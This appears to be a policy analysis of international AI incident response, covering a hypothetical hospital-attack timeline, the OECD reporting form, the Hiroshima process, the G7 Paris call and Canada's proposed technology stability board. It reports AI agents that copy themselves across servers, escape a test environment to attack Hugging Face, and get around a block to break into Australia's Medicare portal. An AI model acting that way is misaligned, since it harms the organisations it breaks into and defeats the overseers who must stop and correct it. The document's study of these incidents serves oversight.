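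A joint AI exercise should include real developers, data centres and hospitals as well as officials. Any timed search of developers' logs should be unannounced and take place at night. Another useful test would repeat the FlowGPT problem, in which the government had to restrain a company it had promoted and funded. RAND has also written a more extreme scenario, in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Rehearsing it might prepare leaders for the worst case, but the ordinary drill would probably find more faults that could be fixed the same week.

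### Seventy-two hours in four countries

Suppose a developer in state A runs AI agents on servers in state B, and the agents disrupt hospitals in states C and D. All four have joined a protocol made from the parts above, with a small central office that forwards messages. The timeline starts when the first hospital fails.

| Hour | What the parties send and decide | What they may refuse |
|---|---|---|
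| 0 | Laboratory and pharmacy systems fail at three hospitals in C. Staff switch to paper and call the national response team. | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The team traces commands to servers in B and suspects an AI agent. C notifies B and the central office, and includes the network addresses. | C may prefer to wait for proof |
| 3 | The central office forwards the message. D has lost systems at two hospitals, finds the same addresses and replies. | D may stay silent to avoid alarming patients |
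| 4 | B calls the data centre, which saves its logs and passes the message to its customer, the developer. | The data centre may refuse to name its customer to C without a court order |
| 6 | The developer matches the addresses, stops the agents it can reach and notifies all four states. | It may withhold the agents' full instructions |
| 9 | The attacks end in C but continue in D, because some agents have copied themselves to other servers in B. B orders the data centre to disconnect those machines. | The data centre may insist on a written order |
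| 14 | C and D request help. The developer's engineers advise them remotely, under agreed terms on secrecy and liability. | The developer may refuse to share the model's weights |
| 24 | C and D tell patients which hospitals are open and say that they suspect an AI agent. | A may refuse to confirm the developer's name publicly |
| 30 | D finds new activity and asks A to suspend the model worldwide. A instead orders the developer to cut all its agents off from outside networks, and promises to review this in 12 hours. | A may refuse full suspension but must give reasons |
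| 42 | The activity has stopped, so A keeps its narrower order. C and D restore systems from backups. | D may dispute the decision and keep blocking the developer's services |
| 72 | The emergency restrictions expire unless A and B renew them. The four states agree which logs to keep and who will investigate. | A may refuse foreign investigators direct access to the model |

To stop most of the agents by hour 6, C needed an address, B needed to know which data centre used that address, and the developer needed a reason to look. Nobody needed to know why the agents had attacked the hospitals. The Hugging Face response lost four days at the step where the developer needed a reason to look.

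In the example, the developer finds the right logs in two hours, which is optimistic. That seems possible with exact times and addresses, but not if the company keeps poor records. If the developer had used all 24 hours that Ortega allows after discovery, its notification could have arrived as late as hour 30. C and D could have blocked the addresses themselves in the meantime, although the agents might then have moved to other servers.

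For the first six hours, the patients' safety would depend mostly on whether the hospitals could work on paper, which the protocol would not affect.

### Uncertain causes, dangerous details and unwilling governments

Finding out who or what caused an incident can take weeks. Truby would let governments act before then on a credible suspicion that AI is involved, since they may never be certain. The hospital example supports this, because a notification is only a request that others check. But suspending a model could harm thousands of innocent users, so it should require stronger evidence, such as a match in the developer's logs.

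Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and shared public findings, but they also describe how disputes over the origin of COVID-19 damaged cooperation. Early messages should therefore report where harmful commands came from without saying who intended the harm. B's government may be innocent even though the commands came from its territory.

Warnings could also help attackers, because someone who reads how a criminal got around one developer's safeguards may try the same method on another model. But other developers need that description to protect their own systems, so complete secrecy would also be dangerous. The European officials faced this dilemma when they debated whether to share threat information only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

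The first notification can usually leave out the dangerous details, for example by reporting that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon without repeating the help. The developer can then give the technical details to a few specialists at other companies and safety institutes, and publish a general account after fixing the weakness. This won't work perfectly, because people leak secrets and governments will disagree about whom to trust. But if an attack is already spreading, prompt details probably help the victims more than they help most attackers.

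The hardest objection is that a government may refuse to suspend its own leading developer. Shamir and colleagues found that officials struggled to act against FlowGPT's maker even when their country was suffering. Acting meant admitting that the government had failed and damaging a company it considered strategically important. A request from abroad would be easier to ignore, especially if it came from a rival that might benefit from the shutdown.

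Supporters of a protocol have several partial replies. The affected countries can ask for a narrower measure, as A offered at hour 30. The state that hosts the servers may be able to act when the developer's home state won't. Truby's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* also cites the international law principle that states should prevent harm to other countries, though this wouldn't force a government to act within hours. A duty to answer each request in writing, with reasons and a review date, would at least make a refusal embarrassing.

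These replies work best when the home government is hesitant. They would do little if that government had decided to protect its developer whatever the consequences, particularly if the servers were also on its territory. The other countries could then only block the developer's services, warn one another and protect their own networks. A protocol would still help them, because they would learn of the refusal within hours and could start those defences sooner.

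## The OECD: shared definitions and a common reporting format

The OECD has defined what counts as an AI incident, runs a public database of incidents and has published a common form for reporting them. It also manages a questionnaire for the G7 on how AI companies handle risk. These help governments learn from past incidents, but none would get an urgent warning to the right office. In February 2026 the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said the reporting work could grow into an international incident response centre. There is no public evidence that anyone had started to build one by 4 December.

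### How far the definitions have spread

The OECD's 2024 definitions of AI incidents and hazards took more than 18 months of discussion between experts and government officials, according to *Name it to tame it*. The four kinds of harm they cover closely match the four in the EU's AI Act. California's law overlaps less with them, because most of its triggers require death, injury or catastrophic damage. If an AI system breached workers' legal rights without hurting anyone, the breach would count as an incident under the OECD's definitions but probably not under California's law.

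Elham Tabassi, a former US government AI adviser, co-chaired the OECD's expert group on incidents. Goreja reports in *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* that in February 2026, nearly two years after the definitions came out, Tabassi was still calling for "standardised definitions of incidents and accidents". Governments evidently don't yet use a common definition.

The OECD's earlier definition of an AI system has had more influence. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said it had shaped both the EU's AI Act and US executive orders, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). His role gives him an interest in saying so, but the precedent suggests that the incident definitions could still spread into national laws.

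### The AI Incidents Monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor is a database of incidents and hazards collected from news reports. In mid-November 2026 it had about 19,000 entries. New entries that week included a hacker in Spain who used AI tools for extortion, and scammers in Serbia who advertised products with AI-generated influencers.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Marko Grobelnik, another co-chair of the expert group, said incidents spike before elections. An election authority could use that pattern to decide when it needs more staff.

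The Monitor measures news coverage, which may not match how much harm AI causes. The OECD's *AI risks and incidents* says that reported incidents have risen steeply since November 2022 but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both trends could simply result from newspapers writing more about AI. TIME describes a project by Arcadia Impact's taskforce and the independent AI Incident Database to interpret such noisy data using techniques from disease surveillance.

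A news-based database also can't contain an incident that nobody has made public. The Medicare intrusion could have entered the Monitor on 24 September at the earliest, 97 days after it happened. The OECD planned to let the public submit cases, which could bring some incidents to light sooner. It designed its common reporting form partly for such submissions.

### The 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, built the form from four existing systems:

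- the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems by their purpose, data, design and effects
- the AI Incident Database, where people review each case of harm or near harm before adding it
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, which holds official notices from 47 jurisdictions
- the AI Incidents Monitor

Together the four systems contained 88 possible criteria. Perset and her colleagues kept 10 because at least three of the systems used them, and added 19 that supplied missing information. They arranged the 29 criteria in eight groups, called dimensions, and made seven criteria mandatory.

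| Dimension | Number of criteria | What they cover | Mandatory criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | What happened, when and where; the AI system and its developer; who is reporting | Title; description; the AI system's link to the incident; submitter; supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type and amount of harm; improper use | Severity; harm type |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected; human rights; the OECD AI principles concerned | None |
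| Economic context | 4 | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; how widely the system was in use | None |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data | None |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems | None |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task and how autonomously it could act | None |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else | None |

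This method favoured criteria that suit a record of past events, because none of the four systems exists to manage an emergency. The recalls portal comes closest, but it publishes decisions that authorities have already made. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that they give no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action after an incident.

The OECD form handles incidents involving several AI systems better than the EU's draft guidance, which assumed that a single system causes each incident, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026). The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. The form's optional field on interacting systems would suit both that crash and the Hugging Face attack.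 But the form has no field for linking reports, so officials looking for a pattern would have to find related cases themselves.

### The Medicare intrusion on the form

OpenAI could have completed the seven mandatory fields as follows on 10 September, the day its email reached Services Australia.

| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal |
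| Description | During an internal test, an agent researching medical spending got around a block, read non-public files, and created a small test file on the server. We found no evidence that it reached patient records. |
| AI system's link to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Security team of the developer, with an email address |
| Supporting material | Extracts from the agent's logs and a list of the files it read |
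| Severity | Hazard or incident |
| Harm type | Public interest or critical infrastructure |

An official could learn from these entries roughly what the agent did and would have evidence to check. But the entries don't include Australia, OpenAI or June, because the form makes the country, developer, AI system's name and date optional. This makes some sense for a form that anyone may use, since a patient may not know which company built a hospital's software, but a developer has no good reason to omit these details.

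The form defines a "direct cause" as a malfunction or erroneous output, which is a poor description of an agent that broke into a server to pursue its assigned task. Severity is even harder to classify, because the OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused harm. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was only a hazard, while Australia could have replied that breaking into a government server is itself harm to property.

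Several facts that a responder needs have no field at all, even an optional one:

- when the developer discovered the incident
- whether the activity is continuing
- whether anyone has told the affected organisation
- what the sender wants the recipient to do
- how far the recipient may pass the information on

The form has no field for the date of discovery, so it would not have shown OpenAI's 29-day delay, and a regulator could not tell from it whether the company had met a deadline that starts at discovery. It has a field for the submitter's email address but not for a telephone number, so an official who read the form at night might have no quick way to reach the developer.

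Governments could fix much of this fairly easily. Perset and her colleagues expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory, so a country could already require developers to give the date, place and system involved. It could also add the missing fields to its own version, but other countries would have to add the same ones to keep the format common.

The form also doesn't specify who would protect the person reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats anonymity and what happens after a report as separate design choices. The OECD form requires the submitter's details, so an employee who reported their own company would have to trust whoever runs the website with those details.

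### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. One of the code's 11 actions is to work towards sharing information about incidents and reporting them, including to governments. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework in February 2025.

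Under the framework, companies fill in a questionnaire about their general practices, including how they manage vulnerabilities and share information about incidents. They don't report individual incidents through it. The OECD encourages companies to update their answers every year and publishes them in full, so companies have good reason to leave out anything that would help an attacker. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* explains that a listing on the OECD's website is not a certification.

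Nineteen companies published answers in April 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The total had reached 25 organisations in nine countries by February 2026 and was still 25 on 4 May, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The French outlet Alliancy called this record modest in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, which is fair for a project backed by the G7.

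The answers cover general risk management more than emergencies. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said that companies increasingly have formal risk processes and internal controls, though the OECD also sees large differences in how mature these are. The evidence on incident handling is indirect but not encouraging. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that committed at the launch to taking part. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no public information on their frameworks for reporting serious incidents, so their published answers were probably too general to count as such information.

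*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that companies benefited from documenting their practices, but that the loose format made their answers hard to compare and it was unclear who the reports were for. It also found that the reports varied in length, from 10 pages for the Japanese company ABEJA to 23 for Amazon. One public document is unlikely to serve both a customer who may want general reassurance and a foreign regulator who wants a telephone number and a deadline.

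The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD (2026). Anthropic was not on the list published in May. Wider participation, including by a preparatory school, may improve everyday practice, but a protocol for advanced AI systems depends mainly on the few companies that build them. The G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

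The OECD's work has settled little for developers. On 16 September, when the OECD's form had been public for 18 months, OpenAI introduced its own scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour and wrote that there was "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" for this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI's statement was reasonable, because the form records an incident but doesn't specify when a developer must disclose one.

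A month later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported working towards international standards while letting each government set its own deadline. He said some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. A two-part OECD form, with a short notification followed by an incident report, could satisfy both.

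### New Delhi and the idea of a response centre

On 18 February 2026, the OECD and The Future Society held a joint session on incident monitoring and response at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to the OECD's *Turning AI ambition into action*. At the summit, Grobelnik described a large gap in current monitoring: "We need to know why the accident happened," but "we don't have any notion of causality". He called for a cycle of detection, analysis, reporting and feedback, and for rapid response as AI systems become more complex.

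His criticism applies to the work he helped to lead. The answer to the form's mandatory question about the AI system's role can show that a system caused an accident, but not why. The fields that come closest to explaining why cover the training data, the model and the steps to reproduce the incident, and they are optional. The Monitor can't fill them in because journalists rarely know the answers. Developers often have the necessary logs, and governments could require them to complete these fields in a later incident report. Responders can usually stop an agent without knowing why it caused an incident, but they need to know this to judge whether the developer can safely switch it back on.

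Two days later, a moderator asked Cormann whether an international incident response centre should be a priority. He answered that the most critical infrastructure to build was "coordinated transparency and incident reporting". He said the common reporting form could over time evolve into a centre that passes alerts between governments and AI companies, without exposing companies to penalties for reporting in good faith.

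Cormann gave no date, budget or staffing plan, and Digital Watch lists the centre's legal authority and governance among the unresolved questions. The promise about penalties would also be hard to keep, because the OECD can't grant a company immunity from prosecution in Australia or from a lawsuit in California. Lawmakers in each country would have to do that.

Later signs of progress are weak. In its account of the summit, the OECD mentions reporting and learning from incidents but not a response centre, although ministers may have discussed one in a closed meeting. Its next expert workshop, on 8 December, is about methods for showing that AI systems are safe, according to the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*. G7 ministers discussed rapid reporting and response in October, but outside the OECD.

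### Should the OECD host a protocol?

Cormann's case for the OECD is based on its existing work. The OECD has permanent staff and a large database, and 50 countries adhere to its AI principles. The United States is also a member, which matters because American companies develop many of the most advanced AI systems and the US government has left WHO.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, supports the OECD's work because small states depend on technology from abroad. She compared AI standards with the safe distance between aircraft taking off, which would be difficult for airlines if every country set a different one. This is a good argument for a common reporting form, but it doesn't show that the OECD should also run an emergency service.

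The main weakness is that China is not an OECD member. This is already a practical problem, because the Chinese developer Moonshot AI is among the companies that have disclosed incidents of misaligned behaviour. If a Chinese company's agent damaged a hospital in Portugal, an OECD contact list might include nobody in Beijing. Truby prefers a UN coordinator because an AI emergency could cross alliances, and that reasoning applies here.

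The OECD can partly answer this objection by working with countries outside its membership. Its recalls portal covers more jurisdictions than the OECD has members. Singapore, which is not a member, co-chairs the Global Partnership on AI, the group of governments that approved the reporting form. Indian and Brazilian experts contributed to the form, though the published list of contributors includes nobody from China.

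Critics can also point out that the work is slow and voluntary. The OECD took 26 months between setting up its expert group and publishing the form. That is quick for diplomacy, where the UN's cyber directory took nine years, but slow compared with the development of AI agents. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned on the same panel as Cormann that rules without an agency to enforce them are "strong on paper". He was talking about Southeast Asia, but his warning also applies to the OECD's voluntary form. OECD members could make the form binding only by consensus.

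Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the OECD is suited to managing a global AI crisis. Its current tools support that doubt, because a database provides no way to reach a developer at night or ask a data centre to disconnect a machine. The OECD could hire staff to pass on warnings around the clock, but they would still need contacts in non-member countries and national authorities willing to act.

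The OECD would be more useful if it shared the work with another body. In a nuclear emergency, its Nuclear Energy Agency gathers information on protective measures, while the IAEA, which has many more members, runs the contact centre. For AI, the OECD could likewise maintain the reporting form and analyse past incidents, while a body that includes China handles urgent messages.

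## The G7 in 2026: Evian, the October ministers' meeting and the Paris call

There is no public evidence that the G7 had adopted a procedure for AI incidents by 4 December 2026. In October its digital ministers discussed the rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI, and its finance ministers agreed to rehearse for such attacks. The Paris call of 9 November, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, contains more detailed promises about incidents. France organised the call while it held the G7 presidency, but the call is a separate declaration, and only two of the seven G7 governments signed it.

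### From AI adoption to AI safety

At their June 2025 summit in Alberta, Canada, the G7 leaders treated AI mainly as an economic subject. Their "Leaders' statement on AI for prosperity" included a competition to speed up governments' use of AI and a roadmap to help small firms adopt it. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) criticised the leaders for saying so little about the most advanced models, since the G7 had earlier written the voluntary code behind the Hiroshima process. The paper described the summit as part of a wider retreat. That year, Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, and the EU had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

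Shamir and Khullar also warned that national rules might be inadequate for an AI system that is trained in one country, deployed in another and causes damage in a third. Australia faced a simpler version of this problem a year later.

Canada kept focusing on AI adoption for the rest of its presidency. In December 2025, G7 ministers in Montréal welcomed a guide and tools to help small and medium-sized firms use AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada advances international cooperation on industry, AI and digital technology* (2025).

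France took over the G7 presidency in 2026 and paid more attention to risks, though the first results were cautious. At a meeting in Paris on 29 May, the digital ministers acknowledged that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to help design chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026). In response, they agreed to hold "further discussions on a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks", in the words of the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. They also adopted shared principles on protecting children online, but were not ready for a similar agreement on advanced AI.

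### Access to models at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026 and discussed AI with company executives over lunch on 17 June. Five days earlier, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because of the US order barring foreign nationals from accessing them. The order overshadowed the discussion, according to SecurityWeek. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised how dangerous such models could be, but he criticised the order as "strictly nationalist".

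The allies' immediate concern was therefore how to keep using American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes the "trusted partnership" as a bid for sharing the most advanced ("frontier") models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the two sides had "complementary strengths", because the United States builds the most capable models and the EU is becoming a leading market for AI in industry.

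Access to models also matters for incident response. A national safety institute that has tested a model can give better advice when an agent built on that model gets into a hospital's network. A country that relies on a foreign model also needs to know before somebody switches it off. The terms of a partnership could, for example, require the US government to warn its partners before it issues another order like the one in June. But a partnership about access would not by itself oblige anyone to report an incident.

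After the lunch, Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, and said safety should not be left to technology companies. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal the next day.

### Two meetings in October

When the digital ministers next met, online on 20 October, Hugging Face and the Australian government had both disclosed break-ins by OpenAI agents. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports three results, with a different verb for each:

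- The ministers "agreed to strengthen cooperation" on AI safety.
- They "agreed to consider" common methods for assessing AI risks.
- They "discussed" how to share information and ensure rapid reporting and responses when a cyberattack involves advanced AI.

The weakest of these verbs applied to incident response. The ministers' own wording may have differed slightly, but there is no public sign that they set a deadline, chose a format or named an office to receive reports. Work on risk assessment had also moved slowly, from "further discussions" in May to considering common methods nearly five months later.

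The ministers' subject was cyberattacks involving AI, which is narrower than AI incidents as a whole. It included criminals using a model to break into a company, a pressing concern for Japan, where unauthorised access to companies' systems had risen sharply. It would presumably also include the Hugging Face attack, although no person ordered it. It would exclude a chatbot teaching somebody to make a poison, because that involves no cyberattack.

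That month, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok alongside the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, according to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. Finance ministries and central banks will write the scenarios, and some may bring in major banks. They plan to use the results to update their response manuals and close gaps in cross-border security.

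This is a firmer commitment than anything the digital ministers are known to have agreed on incidents, because it assigns a specific task to specific officials. However, it covers only the financial system, and the possible participants named so far are banks and other financial firms. Without an AI developer taking part, the exercise would skip the step of identifying whose agents were responsible, which took four days in the Hugging Face case and could be done only with OpenAI's logs.

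### Who signed the Paris call

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video link. They included the leaders of eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. Macron then announced "commitments from everyone" on three priorities, one of which was better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

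The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States took part in the meeting but are not listed. Four civil society organisations and ten companies also signed. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, so both the company whose agents carried out the July attack and the company they attacked are signatories. Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

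The published lists do not all agree. The Dutch government's copy lists nine leaders and nine companies. Nine leaders attended, counting Macron, so the Dutch figure probably includes some who did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters. But Elbalad News reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his government had decided not to sign.

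The Paris call is not a G7 document. Only two of the six governments on Canada's list of signatories are G7 members. Companies also signed the call, which they don't do with a G7 communiqué. The declaration mentions the "G7 Evian AI meeting" only as one of several earlier efforts, alongside the Seoul AI summit and a UN Security Council meeting. Politically, though, the call did grow out of Evian. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of the contacts that leaders and AI executives made there.

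Because France worked outside the G7, it did not need the consent of the United States, and other governments and companies can still sign the text. But no G7 government has to treat it as group policy, and the next presidency does not have to follow it up.

Japan refused even though its government broadly shares the aim. It disagreed with close allies about which framework to use. At the meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called loss of control a new security challenge and offered closer cooperation on risk assessment and information sharing, according to the Japanese outlet ASCII.jp. But she said there were various approaches to safety, including different forms of oversight, and urged other countries to make effective use of the Hiroshima process, which Japan had started. Kihara said it was too early to prejudge any particular approach.

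### What the signatories promised

Canada's copy of the declaration and ABC Color's summary of the French presidency's statement show how the promises differ in strength.

| Subject | Who promised | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Policymakers, researchers and developers | They are "committed to establishing" a common framework and "agree to publish" findings that are not sensitive |
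| Safety standards | All signatories | They "commit to ensure strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Early warning | All signatories | To strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents |
| International cooperation | All signatories | To study whether to create a dedicated mechanism |
| Interrupting models | Developers | To set up ways of interrupting their models |
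| Whistleblowers | Governments | To open secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks |
| Liability | Policymakers | To clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |

The signatories of the Paris call say their discussions highlighted "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting. But on cooperation between states, which would turn a report into an international warning, they promise only to explore whether a mechanism would help. The call therefore does not create a network of contact points.

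It is also unclear who has to warn whom. Global News quotes the declaration as covering "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Under that wording, OpenAI might have owed Australia a warning about the Medicare intrusion. But the company could have argued that the incident was not serious, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Even if both had agreed it was serious, OpenAI could have told only the US government or another developer and claimed to have shared an alert.

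In the Dutch copy, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control. BetaKit describes a stronger commitment, to shut systems down "when things go awry". Shutdown mechanisms are necessary, but the promise to have them doesn't settle who decides to use them, or whether a developer must obey a foreign government that asks for a shutdown. In the European exercises with the fictional FlowGPT, officials struggled with the shutdown decision even though the developer was in their own country.

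The French presidency's statement includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Press accounts of the call mention no deadline for notification either. A company could therefore take 29 days to report an intrusion, as OpenAI did, and still say it was strengthening its early warning system.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content, but that it had no "teeth" and no regulators to follow it up. As evidence that voluntary standards achieve little, he pointed to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian town where a school shooting took place after OpenAI allegedly failed to pass on a warning sign.

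His criticism is convincing for the first months after the declaration, when a company that breaks its promise risks only its reputation. The call may still have an effect later, because a government drafting a reporting law can now point to the companies' signatures if they object. Macron also intends to go beyond a declaration. He told Les Echos that France would promote European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). dpa-AFX found no EU representatives on the attendance list, which is odd if that is his plan.

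### The case for the G7

Shamir and Khullar make the most direct argument for using the G7. They write that its members largely control the AI supply chain, and that no other international forum combines leading developers and users of AI with established security cooperation. They suggest starting with work that requires no member to give up a competitive advantage, including coordinated disclosure by AI companies and shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. Both would help responders. For example, if one member's cyber agency had seen the same unusual commands as Hugging Face, comparing what they had seen might have pointed to a common source sooner.

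A small group should also be quicker to organise. A contact list for seven governments would take far less work than the UN's cyber directory, and the seven already trust one another with sensitive information. The planned financial exercises support this argument, since finance deputies who met regularly were able to prepare the idea, leaving ministers only to approve it.

The claim about control of the supply chain needs qualifying, because most of the developers involved in known incidents are American companies under US law. The other six governments could share warnings among themselves, but in most cases only the US government could order the developer to act. An agreement with the United States alone would therefore give an affected country much of the same benefit. The G7's advantage is that the United States would find it harder to ignore a joint request from six allies than a request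 from one.

The G7 covers the countries where AI developers are based better than it covers the countries where victims live. Australia is not a member, so a G7 contact list might not have helped anyone in the Medicare case. The members could fix this with little effort by publishing their contact points and accepting notifications from any country.

### The case against it

China's absence is harder to correct. Truby argues for a UN coordinator because an AI emergency could cross alliances, and this applies even more to the G7 than to the OECD because the G7 is smaller. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway have also sought a wider forum. In September they launched a call for governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents and to explore a new institution under the UN, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders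 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Canada and Germany. Canada is the only G7 country to back both this call and the Paris call, since France did not endorse this one and Germany is missing from Canada's list for the Paris call. If G7 members cannot agree on a text about incidents, the group's small size is less of an advantage than it appears.

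The G7 can involve some non-members without admitting them. At Evian, India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' text on protecting minors online (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors*, 2026). India could join a G7 incident network in the same way. Including China would be much harder, because the members would be sharing intelligence on attacks that some of them might suspect China of carrying out.

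The G7's lack of a permanent secretariat matters more for emergencies than for exercises. Finance ministries can run a simulation with their own staff, but someone has to be on duty day and night to receive notifications. The members could take turns, or pay the OECD, which already monitors the Hiroshima code for them.

Changing priorities may be the G7's most immediate problem. Within a year, its emphasis moved from AI adoption under Canada's presidency to risk under France's, though the change of presidency was not the only reason. The Canadian government that hosted the 2025 summit later signed the Paris call and proposed a technology stability board, which suggests that the incidents of 2026 changed its priorities too.

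Under the usual rotation, the United States takes over the presidency in 2027. That could help, because it has more authority over the main developers than any other member, and Bessent's participation in the November meeting shows some interest. But the US government did not sign the call, and its June order restricted its allies' access to two models. As host, it could put rapid notification on the leaders' agenda or leave it off. If it is left off, the other members could continue through their own ministries' exercises and separate declarations, but without the government best placed to stop an American company's agents.

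## The G20: Canada's proposed technology stability board

Canada wants governments to create a "technology stability board", an international body for AI safety modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system. As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign that the board had members, a budget or a charter. Canadian ministers have described it mainly as a body that would test AI models before release, which is a different job from responding to incidents.

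### What Canada has proposed

Prime Minister Mark Carney said in mid-September that an AI safety board along the lines of the FSB would make sense. He became the FSB's chairman in November 2011 and later won a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting with G20 ministers about AI safety on 18 September and discussed the proposed board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

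Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. He was particularly concerned about groups of agents that break out of a test environment and do things nobody asked them to do, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. He has not said publicly whether a developer could release a model that failed the board's tests, or what the board would do if a model passed and then caused harm.

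On 25 September, two days after Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare intrusion, Solomon told an audience in Toronto, "We need kind of like a red phone." He was referring to the Cold War crisis link between Washington and Moscow, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on ‘pragmatic’ approach to AI regulation, minister says*. He didn't say who would have such a phone, or whether the board would run it.

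In late November attackers got into the Canadian government's systems. Global News (2026) reported that the attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents in an online export control system. The government said the attackers had used AI. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that the need for a board had become "more urgent" and that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly", but he would not confirm that it would be created. He announced $2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly for tools that detect threats earlier.

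### How much incident response the proposal contains

The proposal so far includes little about how to respond to incidents. Testing can prevent some incidents, but it might not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, which happened during an internal test. A board that examined models shortly before release might not yet have seen the model involved, or might have seen only a safer version.

Testing might not have stopped the attack on Canada either. Solomon said attackers use AI to find existing weaknesses in computer systems, and defenders use the same ability to find and fix them. A board could therefore approve a model that criminals later misuse. In the first hours of such an attack, a government needs to know which AI system the attackers are using and whether its developer can cut them off. Solomon declined to give details of the investigation, so it is unclear whether Canada had this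 information.

Press accounts also say the board would help countries report safety incidents. This is closer to incident response, but it could mean only another reporting form.

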